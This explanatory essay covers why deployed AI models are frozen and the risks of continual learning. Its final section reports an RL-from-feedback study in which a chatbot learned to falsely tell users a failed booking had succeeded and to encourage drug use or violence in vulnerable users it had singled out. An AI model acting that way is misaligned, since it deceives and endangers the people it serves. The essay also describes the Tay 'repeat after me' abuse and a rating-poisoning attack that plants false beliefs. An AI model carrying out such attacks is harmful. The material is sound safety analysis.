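# Why deployed AI systems are frozen, and how systems that keep learning could be governed

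## What do "locked" and "adaptive" mean for a deployed system?

Most artificial intelligence systems in public use are locked, or frozen, which means they do not learn from the data they process after release. A company trains a model on a large body of data, tests it and releases it. The model then sorts images or answers questions without learning from them, and when the company wants a better model, it trains a new version to replace the old one. A smaller group of systems, including some spam filters and some of the recommenders that fill social media feeds, are adaptive, which means they keep learning from the data they process in use. The technology often permits either arrangement, so the choice depends largely on safety, law and cost.

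Much of the vocabulary comes from medical regulation, where officials have to know exactly what they have approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The agency evaluates each device at a single point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, so a device that changes itself during clinical use fits badly into this process.

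### Weights, training and use

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. It can be written as $y = f(x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $\theta$ is the adjustable numbers, called parameters or, in a neural network, weights. In a very simple spam filter, $x$ is the list of words in an email, $\theta$ holds one number per word showing how strongly that word indicates spam, and $y$ is the email's total score. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has the same general form but far more weights. Its input is text, and its output is a set of probabilities for what comes next.

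Training sets $\theta$. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the right answers and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Use, or inference, runs $f$ on a new input and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. So a model stays locked unless somebody builds a system to update it. That system needs a supply of fresh examples, a source of right answers for them, and a process that writes new weights back into the live model. The right answers are often hard to get, since nobody routinely checks a deployed filter's decisions.

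### The FDA's definition, and where it strains

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on software that changes after approval, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It defines a locked algorithm as one that always returns an identical output for an identical input and "does not change with use", and gives static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers as examples. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan could get one reading before a change and a different one after it.

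The paper divides adaptation into two stages. The algorithm learns, for instance when new cases enter its training database, and it updates when the new version goes into service. A system could learn every minute but update once a month, and between updates it would behave exactly like a locked one. The paper also lists possible purposes for adaptation, such as fitting a device to the local patient population, to a particular physician's preferences, or even to a changed intended use. Adapting to local patients or physicians would presumably leave different hospitals with different devices under one name.

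Manufacturers still modify "locked" algorithms at intervals by training them on new data, then manually verifying and validating the result, according to *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.*, issued with the discussion paper. Gottlieb's example of an adaptive algorithm was a breast cancer detector that learns from the mammograms it reads in practice to improve its confidence or identify subtypes of cancer. The FDA's online glossary is stricter, describing a locked model as one whose parameters or configuration "cannot be updated". The two accounts agree if "locked" applies to each version, so that a maker who ships version 2 replaces version 1 rather than updating it.

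The 2019 definition requires that equal inputs give equal outputs and that use leaves the system unchanged. A chatbot with fixed weights meets the second condition but usually fails the first, partly because most chatbots choose their words with some deliberate randomness. Turning off that randomness does not make the outputs fully consistent. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models (2026)*, a preprint, repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, the setting that removes random choice, and still got distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs from gpt-4o-mini and 9% from llama3.1-8b. Most of the differences were small, with average word overlap between answers of 0.89 and 0.97 respectively, where 1 means the same set of words. Both models are small and old by now, so the figures show that the effect exists but are weak evidence of its size in current products.

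A language model can answer the same prompt differently because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The batch size varies with traffic, and the arithmetic for any one request comes out slightly differently in batches of different sizes, according to an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab relayed by the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). The lab rewrote the relevant calculations and got a small model, Qwen3-8B, to give the same answer every time. The model was not learning before or after the fix. For language models, then, the useful half of the FDA's definition is the second, that the system does not change with use. A locked language model is best understood as one whose learned parameters stay the same until the maker ships a new version.

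### How often a system changes

The FDA's paper places devices on a spectrum from locked to continuously learning, and most real systems fall between the two ends. Suppose a new scam appears, a fake courier message asking for a small customs fee, and consider how a spam filter would handle it under five update schedules.

| Schedule | What happens to the filter | Check before the change reaches users |
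|---|---|---|
| Never | The maker ships one set of weights, and the courier scam gets through for as long as the filter runs | One full test, before release |
| Yearly | The maker retrains on the past year's mail and replaces the filter | Weeks of testing, if the maker wants them |
| Weekly | The maker retrains on last week's mail, and the scam lasts some days | A short test, with a person still able to read the results |
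| Hourly | Software retrains on the latest reports and installs the result | Automatic tests only, in practice |
| After each message | The filter adjusts itself as mail arrives, and the next copy of the scam may already score higher | None for the individual change; the maker can only test the learning rule in advance |

Going down the table, the filter catches new scams sooner and the maker knows less about what is running at any moment.

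Regulators can also distinguish locked from adaptive systems by who makes the change, rather than by speed. The FDA did this in its guidance on pre-approved change plans, which let a maker ship listed changes without a new application. The December 2024 version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency replaced in August 2025, reserved "continuous learning" for modifications that software implements automatically. It classed modifications as manual if they involved human input, review or decision. Read literally, this definition would cover a filter that retrained and reinstalled itself once a year without review, but not one whose hourly updates an engineer approved. The 2019 paper was looser, describing the adaptive process as only "possibly" fully automated. A reader who sees a product called "adaptive" therefore needs to know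 both how often it changes and whether a person reviews the changes. International regulators have not settled the definition either. A draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), covers machine-learning devices in general and adds that generative, autonomous or adaptive models may need additional considerations.

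SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, runs on two of these schedules at once. It adds up points from many separate tests and, according to the email-services site Egressif, tags a message as spam at 5.0 points by default. SpamAssassin's *sa-update* manual describes a program that fetches new hand-written rules from a chosen channel and can verify a cryptographic signature on them. An old configuration file from the Linux distribution Fedora, *Spamassassin Rules Updates*, ran that program once a day. The manual marks as dangerous an option that lets an update load new program code along with the rules.

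The other schedule is to learn message by message. SpamAssassin has a statistical component, called Bayes, that learns which words turn up in spam. According to the documentation for its auto-learning plugin, SpamAssassin adds mail that scores below 0.1 to the training data as genuine and mail that scores above 12.0 as spam, during scanning and without any user action. It doesn't learn from mail that scores in between, including many messages that it tags as spam. The plugin also ignores the Bayes component's own verdict when it computes the score for learning. Otherwise the component could train on its own verdicts, which would tend to reinforce early mistakes. A message also needs at least 3 points from its header and 3 from its body before the filter learns it as spam, so there is no use in setting the threshold for learning spam below 6.

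An optional setting makes the component learn only from messages that it got wrong. The documentation mildly recommends it because it usually works very well and slows the database's growth, but the setting is off by default. Even for this small adaptive system, its makers made many decisions about when it should not learn.

### Which part changes

Which part of a system changes matters as much as how often it changes, because a modern system is more than its weights. A filter built around a language model can be written more fully as $y = f(x; \theta, p, m, e)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $p$ is the prompt (the standing instructions that the operator puts in front of every request), $m$ is stored memory and $e$ is whatever outside tools and services the system consults. A change to any of the four can alter the verdict on the same email.

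- **Weights.** The maker trains the model on examples of the courier scam, and the new weights recognise it and, with luck, its relatives.
- **Prompt.** The operator adds one sentence telling the model to distrust any request for a customs fee. This takes a minute and no training at all, and it affects every user at once.
- **Stored memory.** The filter keeps a note that a certain user always rescues messages from one genuine courier, and reads the note back the next time. The weights are as frozen as before (whether the whole system still deserves the word is a harder question, especially for software agents).
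- **Connected tools.** The filter asks an outside service whether a sender's address has a bad reputation. SpamAssassin has a whole family of such network checks. An email that passed on Monday can fail on Tuesday because somebody else's list gained an entry, though nobody has touched the filter.

The FDA's glossary partly covers this by mentioning "configuration" alongside parameters, since a prompt counts as configuration. But the vocabulary developed around single classifiers and fits the last two settings poorly.

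These outer parts can matter a great deal. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), staff of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "systems gain" for capability that comes from tools, prompts and surrounding software after ordinary training has ended. Their main example is Big Sleep, in which Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. They report that it became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. They also acknowledge that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance capability. Because they argue from selected cases, their paper does not show how often the exceptions occur. Still, one such case is enough to show that freezing a model's weights after testing them does not limit what the finished system can do.

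### Drift, forgetting and online learning

Drift is a change in the world that a model was trained to deal with. The FDA's glossary defines data drift as a change in the inputs a deployed model receives, for instance when patient demographics or methods of data collection shift. Machine-learning researchers also count a change in the link between inputs and right answers. Courier messages used to be nearly always genuine; once scammers start to imitate them, the same words deserve a different score. (The preprint on repeated prompts uses "drift" for something else, variation between answers to an unchanged question.)

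Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a neural network trains on new material. The same weights serve many tasks, so adjusting them to recognise the courier scam can make the network worse at recognising fake lotteries. Goemans and colleagues, in a single sentence, give this as the reason why current language models are "largely static", but it is surely only part of the reason. Word-count filters have this problem much less, because a new message only adds to the tallies for its own words.

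Online learning means updating a model's parameters continuously, or in very small batches, as data arrive. In its simplest form, each example updates the parameters once: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(f(x_t;\theta_t), y_t)$, where $\ell$ measures the error on example $t$, the gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With a large $\eta$, the model adapts quickly to drift in the data but also quickly forgets what it learned earlier. Continual learning, a related term, also aims to retain what the model already knew while taking in new data over time, according to the FDA's glossary.

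### Systems built to learn as they run

Some older programs learn as a by-product of doing their tasks, with no split between training and use. Among them are cognitive architectures, which are software models of how a mind works. Two of the best known are Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed from the early 1980s, and ACT-R, which grew out of John Anderson's work at Carnegie Mellon University. Soar holds much of its knowledge as if-then rules. When its rules fail to settle what to do next, it works the problem out step by step and stores the result as a new rule, which gives the answer directly when the same situation comes up again. ACT-R gives each stored fact an activation, $B = \ln \sum_j t_j^{-d}$, where $t_j$ is the time since the fact's $j$-th use and $d$ is a decay rate, usually 0.5. Each use makes the fact easier to retrieve, and it becomes harder to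 retrieve as time passes without use. A language model can also learn from the text within a conversation, but its weights do not change after release, however much it is used.

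## Why freeze a system that could keep learning?

A company that can train a language model can also keep training it on recent conversations. Most don't, because a fixed version is easier to test, repair and take responsibility for, and because further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data are harmless. Some researchers add that companies have little choice, because current models are bad at learning new things.

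### What a fixed version makes possible

Suppose a company gives its chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses 990 of them. That 99% refusal rate was measured on $f(x;\theta_0)$, the model with one particular set of weights. Further training produces $f(x;\theta_1)$, which may not refuse at the same rate. Engineers can't tell which answers will change by comparing the two sets of weights, because each weight contributes to a great many answers, so they have to run the test again. A company that releases two versions a year can do this, but one that updated its model after every message hardly could, especially since detecting small declines takes many test cases. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) points out that research on misbehaving models usually evaluates a "static snapshot", while a system that changes can develop new risks after the evaluation.

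Engineers can also reproduce faults in a fixed version. If a user complains that the chatbot gave a wrong drug dose on Tuesday, an engineer can load the same weights on Friday, enter the same prompt and usually see the same kind of mistake. If the weights have changed several hundred times since Tuesday, she needs a copy of the exact version the user was using. Then she has to find the update that introduced the fault, and undoing it may also undo whatever later updates built on it. Mao (2026), in *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture*, argues for making weights permanently read-only because changes to them are hard to audit, trace to a cause and reverse. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how hard these tasks are in practice.

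One reason to freeze a model is that giving each user a copy that learns from that user alone would take far more storage and make serving less efficient. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. A server can load one shared copy once and answer many people's requests in the same batch. A million diverging copies would take up 100 million gigabytes, and the server would have to swap weights in and out as requests arrived. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces this problem by leaving the main weights alone and training a small add-on. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an add-on of rank 16 has $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16$, or about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the block. Storage and serving are therefore weaker reasons to freeze a model than they first look, and they don't apply to a single shared model that learns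 from everybody. With a shared model, though, some users can change the system for all the others, including on purpose.

Responsibility is also easier to assign for a frozen system, because one company chose the weights and released them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked who is liable if a model's creator builds in safety mechanisms, a customer accidentally removes them through further training, and the customer's product then does harm. They thought that the further training might break the causal link to the creator, and that it was unclear whether existing law would make anyone liable. Their example is a company that builds a tutoring app for schoolchildren and relies on the safety of the original model. If the model also learned from the children, they too would have changed it without knowing, and responsibility would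 be even harder to assign.

### Harmless data can weaken safety behaviour

Qi and colleagues also tested whether this accident happens. Developers give chatbots their safety behaviour late in training, by rewarding them for declining certain requests or showing them examples of refusals. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass through the data on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

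Training on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, another such dataset, the rates rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. Training on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 91.8%. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7% with 500 of them and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times its rate before training. The scores depend on an automated judge, and both models are long out of date, but the effect also appears in newer models.

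A system that kept learning would go through many rounds of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested something closer to this in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained small open models on three harmless tasks in a row (writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions), with 5,000 examples of each, in all six possible orders. At each stage they gave the model 240 harmful requests, and another model judged whether it had complied. In every order, the models complied with more harmful requests at the end than at the start. On average, the compliance rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

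Llama complied with 10.4% of harmful requests after learning the science questions first, but with 47.7% on average when it learned them after two other updates. A developer who tested the science update on a fresh copy of the model would have badly underestimated the damage it could do to a model already updated twice.

The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old material into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to each task: 350 harmful requests with refusals, and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. They trained the model either directly on those answers or to reproduce the scores the original model had given to each possible next word. The table shows averages over the three orders in which they ran every variant.

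| Training | Mistral: complies with harmful requests | Mistral: refuses harmless look-alikes | Llama: complies with harmful requests | Llama: refuses harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks plus the safety answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks plus the original model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

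Training on the safety answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Copying the original model's scores kept both models near where they began. That was a good result for Llama, at least on harmful requests, but a poor one for Mistral, which had complied with about half of the harmful requests before further training. Llama's refusals of harmless look-alikes also fell from 72.4% to 11.1% after ordinary training, so part of the apparent loss of safety is probably a general shift towards complying with requests.

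Scores on the three tasks were about the same with and without replay, so a developer who watched only those scores couldn't have distinguished a Mistral model that complied with 70% of harmful requests from one that complied with 1%.

The researchers chose the training data in both experiments, but the maker of a system that learns in use often couldn't. Shao and colleagues studied models that generate their own training data. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between setting itself coding problems and solving them. They tested the model on harmful requests every 10 steps of a 200-step run, and its rate of safe answers declined gradually. Some of their starting models were base versions, without the usual chat training, and so presumably had less safety behaviour to lose. They also tested a computer-using agent before and after it trained on tasks built around its own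 recent failures. After the training, it clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided and carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

### Why refusals fade

Ordinary training data contain no refusals, so nothing in the training rewards the model for keeping them. That alone would not make refusals disappear. Let $L_{task}$ be the model's error on the new task and $L_{safe}$ its error on a set of harmful requests that it ought to refuse. One training step moves the weights to $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{task}$, and for a small step the error on safety changes by approximately

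$$L_{safe}(\theta') - L_{safe}(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{safe} \cdot \nabla L_{task}.$$

The product of the two gradients is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, so learning the task improves safety slightly, but it is negative if they point in opposing directions, and each step then makes safety a little worse. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the two are often negatively correlated, so the damage accumulates during training. The proposed remedy is to keep each update at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, which makes the product zero.

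Researchers haven't settled on why harmless training can weaken a model's safety behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, or that safety behaviour resides in a sparse set of weights that later training easily disturbs. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that refusals depend on an internal routing mechanism that harmless training disrupts, which would explain why safety behaviour is easy to lose and fairly easy to restore.

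Engineers can't yet look inside an updated model to check whether it will still refuse harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the pattern of internal activity that earlier work had linked to refusal. In Mistral, copying the original model's scores preserved this pattern almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.976, where 1 is identical), yet the model complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. The version trained on safety answers preserved the pattern much less well (0.718) but complied with 1.0%. Developers still have to test the outputs of each new version, and freezing the model avoids that expense.

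### Is the freeze a choice?

If developers freeze models to make them easier to test and repair, they could let the models keep learning whenever they judged the benefits to be worth the loss. Catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older abilities, would give developers much less choice. Goemans and colleagues say it is why today's language models are largely static. Researchers have reported such damage from fine-tuning in many experiments. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) even suggests that the loss of safety behaviour is a structural property of fine-tuning.

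Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, a paper from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Apple, disagree. They argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from the training settings. Researchers commonly choose the settings that give the highest score on the new task, and these tend to be aggressive ones that also do the most damage. Joshi and colleagues instead chose settings by the sum

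$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R,$$

where $\Delta_L$ is the gain on the new task and $\Delta_R$ is the change, usually a loss, in nine older abilities. The nine include coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and two are safety measures: resistance to trick prompts and refusal of harmful ones.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use software tools. A lower learning rate with smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's older abilities. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, the gentler settings also did better than the aggressive ones on the new task, with essentially no forgetting. The researchers also trained a model on science questions and then on tool use, and it kept its ability to answer science questions when they used gentler settings in the second round.

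These results weaken the claim that forgetting forces developers to freeze, but they don't refute it. Two rounds of training are far fewer than a live system would go through in a week. The tool-use test had only 97 examples, which Joshi and colleagues used both to pick the settings and to report the result. Their method also requires a list of older abilities to check, so a model could lose an unlisted ability without anyone noticing. Standard settings don't guarantee safety either. Qi and colleagues followed Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2, and its harmfulness rate still reached 16.1%.

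Older systems suggest that freezing is in good part a choice. SpamAssassin's developers restricted its learning even though a filter based on word counts loses little of what it has learned when it trains on new mail, and makers of medical devices check each retrained version before they release it.

The two explanations overlap, since a model that stops refusing has forgotten something. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as forgetting and tries remedies from research on continual learning. But if a new training method preserved every ability that developers know how to test, most companies would probably still hold each update back for testing, because they would still need to reproduce faults and answer for harm. This suggests that forgetting is not the main obstacle to letting models learn live. It does seem to be the better explanation for why nobody switches on learning after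 each message in a large language model.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error towards a goal), think the present arrangement limits how far AI can improve. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human-written data that can improve a strong model, and that a model that learns by imitating people can't easily discover what people don't know. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Sutton repeated the point in Shanghai that September, calling for data that "grows and improves as the AI agent becomes stronger", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025).

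Silver and Sutton complain that in current language models "little or no information carries over from one episode to the next". A person who takes up a new job or language improves over months by noticing what went wrong and adjusting, while a chatbot starts each conversation roughly where it started the last. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant that follows someone's sleep and exercise for months and changes its advice according to what has worked, and a science agent that learns from its own experiments.

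Silver and Sutton also make a safety argument against freezing. A fixed system, they write, can "become maladapted to the changing world into which it is deployed", for instance after a pandemic or a hardware failure, while a learning agent could adjust. A learning agent could also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, and its developers could gradually correct a badly chosen goal before it did serious harm. But Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also admit that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment" when goals are corrected by trial and error.

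Silver and Sutton's best evidence supports only part of their case. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems, started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence for learning from experience, but AlphaProof had software to check its proofs and could practise without affecting any users. A company could train an agent this way for months and then release it frozen. Only their argument about carrying information from one episode to the next requires the agent to learn after release, and they allow that it might do so without changing its weights.

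Goemans and colleagues treat learning after release as a future development. They expect it to give models more current knowledge and help them adapt to changing situations and individual users. They also warn that a model that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour if malicious users feed it bad data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. They suggest monitoring models after deployment, but add that much will depend on how developers implement continual learning.

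## What happened to chatbots that learned from their users?

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages on Twitter. Writers on AI have cited Tay ever since as a warning against systems that learn from the public, though the evidence that users actually retrained it is weaker than the story suggests. Later experiments with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many chatbots now show beside each answer give stronger grounds for worry.

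### Tay

Tay imitated a young American woman and chatted on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Its website claimed that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. An article from the time in the AI Incident Database, apparently from the Washington Post, noted that Microsoft had said little about how this learning would work. A few hours after the launch, somebody posted a link to Tay on the anonymous forum 4chan and urged people to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages.

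Microsoft explained the failure in two ways. In an emailed statement quoted by Snopes (2016), the company attributed it to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson instead blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which need not involve learning. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in a blog post (Vanian 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He said that Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing, and it posted tweets about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

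The usual story, that users taught Tay to be offensive, is true only if what one user typed changed what Tay later said to others. Many of the worst tweets don't meet this condition, because Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Users dictated a slur, photographed the result and passed it around as Tay's opinion. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that traced some of the tweets at the time, found no evidence that Tay later reused the dictated text, though its author soon added an example that didn't involve the command. A later post, flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, argues that nobody taught Tay anything and that the trolls found an unguarded command. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built the command in or Tay picked it up. Bots can also produce offensive output without learning. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*,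 recalled that people had earlier got a Coca-Cola bot to tweet *Mein Kampf*.

The best evidence that Tay absorbed what users told it is a reply that nobody dictated. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A press report from the time took this as a sign that some of the abuse was sinking in, and a later retrospective said outright that Tay had "internalized" the trolls' language (both are in the AI Incident Database). But the sentence could also have come from material that Microsoft gave Tay before the launch. Distinguishing the two explanations would require Tay's answers to the same question before and after the 4chan campaign, or a copy of what it had stored, and the reporting contains neither.

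The record shows that users coordinated to abuse Tay, that Tay often repeated what users told it to say, and that it gave a few offensive replies of unknown origin. Users may well have retrained Tay, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown that they did. Papers such as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) still list Tay as an example of data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from.

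Microsoft had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Millions of young people there chatted with it, often when they were lonely or had lost a job, according to a New York Times report quoted in Santa Clara University's comparison of the two bots. Lee also contrasted them in his apology. The bots had different languages, audiences and national settings, so the comparison can't show what protected XiaoIce. It does suggest that a test with one group of users is a poor guide to how another group will behave. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a 2022 study of trolls, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta drew a similar lesson and expected the best filter to vary from place to place.

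### BlenderBot 3

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an agent that "continually" learns, but a footnote explains that training would happen in large successive batches and that the model "is not updated online". Each version therefore stayed fixed while people talked to it, and their conversations could only affect a later version.

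Users could mark any reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and after a thumbs down the site prompted them for a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude". A separate classifier, trained to label text as safe or unsafe, checked both the user's message and the bot's reply. If it labeled either one unsafe, the bot changed the subject. In early use, people marked 0.16% of the largest model's messages as rude or inappropriate.

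Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed about a quarter as adversarial because the classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, a cut-off they admitted was fairly arbitrary. Paid online workers judged 75.4% of users' messages to be good in ordinary conversations but only 45.5% in adversarial ones. The bot's replies deteriorated less, with the share judged inappropriate rising from 0.59% to 2.4%.

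People who abused the bot often still rated it honestly. In adversarial conversations, the paid workers agreed with 80.9% of users' thumbs-up ratings, compared with 91.7% in other conversations. A company that threw out every rating from a rude user would lose many sound ratings.

The researchers next trained a reward model, which predicts whether a person would call a reply good, and used it to label the bot's past replies. They trained BlenderBot to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. The new model, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. In trials on a smaller version, adding the users' own messages to the training data made the bot slightly worse, probably because of how people wrote to it.

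Training on the reward model's labels improved the small model's ratings but not its safety. On the hardest adversarial conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then added examples in which the bot declined to discuss a sensitive subject, along with counterexamples to stop it declining in harmless conversations. Safe replies rose to 99.6%, and the reward model's score for the bot's replies stayed at 90.4%.

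### How a few ratings can change everyone's answers

When a company trains a chatbot on user ratings, each rating has a small influence on the next version. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. If a user rates $y$ up, training adjusts $\theta$ to raise this probability, and if the user rates it down, training lowers it. All users then get the model with the new $\theta$, which can also change the answers to questions that nobody rated.

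The harm that one person can do this way seems limited, because users can only rate the model's answers, not write them, and one person's ratings should have little effect among everybody else's. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions with a simulated attacker who words requests so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down.

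Researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 10% of which came from an attacker. One false claim concerned an invented animal called a "wag". The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% with a more effective form of request. The rate for a false story about the stock market rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a company that checked only general ability would not have noticed the false beliefs.

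Diluting the attack had little effect. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false market story 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary ratings concern unrelated questions, so their gradients are nearly at right angles to the attacker's and don't cancel them. The attacker's gradients all point the same way and add up. If they are right, an attacker needs a certain number of ratings rather than a certain share, so a popular chatbot isn't much safer than an obscure one.

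The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were false, the model returned to its original answers about the invented animal and the market. With 10,000 ratings, half of them false, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after the standard attack. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already produce the insecure pattern, so the attack only had to make that pattern more likely. They also describe the attack as working with a second common training method, but its effect there was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open answers, far below the main result.

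The study tested small open models, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. An account that rated the same claim several hundred times would probably look suspicious too. The study is good evidence that ratings can plant facts and habits as well as change a chatbot's tone, but it doesn't show that anyone could do this to a large commercial product. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) cites similar evidence from an earlier experiment, published in 2024, in which corrupting about 1% of the feedback doubled a model's toxicity whenever certain trigger words appeared.

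### Honest users can mislead a model too

Ratings can go wrong even when nobody attacks the system, as OpenAI found in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far this could go in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with ordinary safety training, through repeated rounds of conversation and rating. Other language models played the users in four settings: therapy-like chats, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and politics.

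Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the reservation tool always failed, and simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted that encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background details and behaved properly with the rest. Some invented numbers show why training rewards this. Suppose sound advice earns an average rating of 0.9 from ordinary users and 0.3 from vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns 0.1 and 0.9. The average rating under each policy is then:

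- Sound advice for everyone: $0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.888$
- Encouragement for everyone: $0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.116$
- Sound advice for most users and encouragement for the vulnerable: $0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.900$

The gain from singling out vulnerable users is small, but training keeps pushing the model towards it. The behaviour is also hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish the model trained with that share of vulnerable users from the original.

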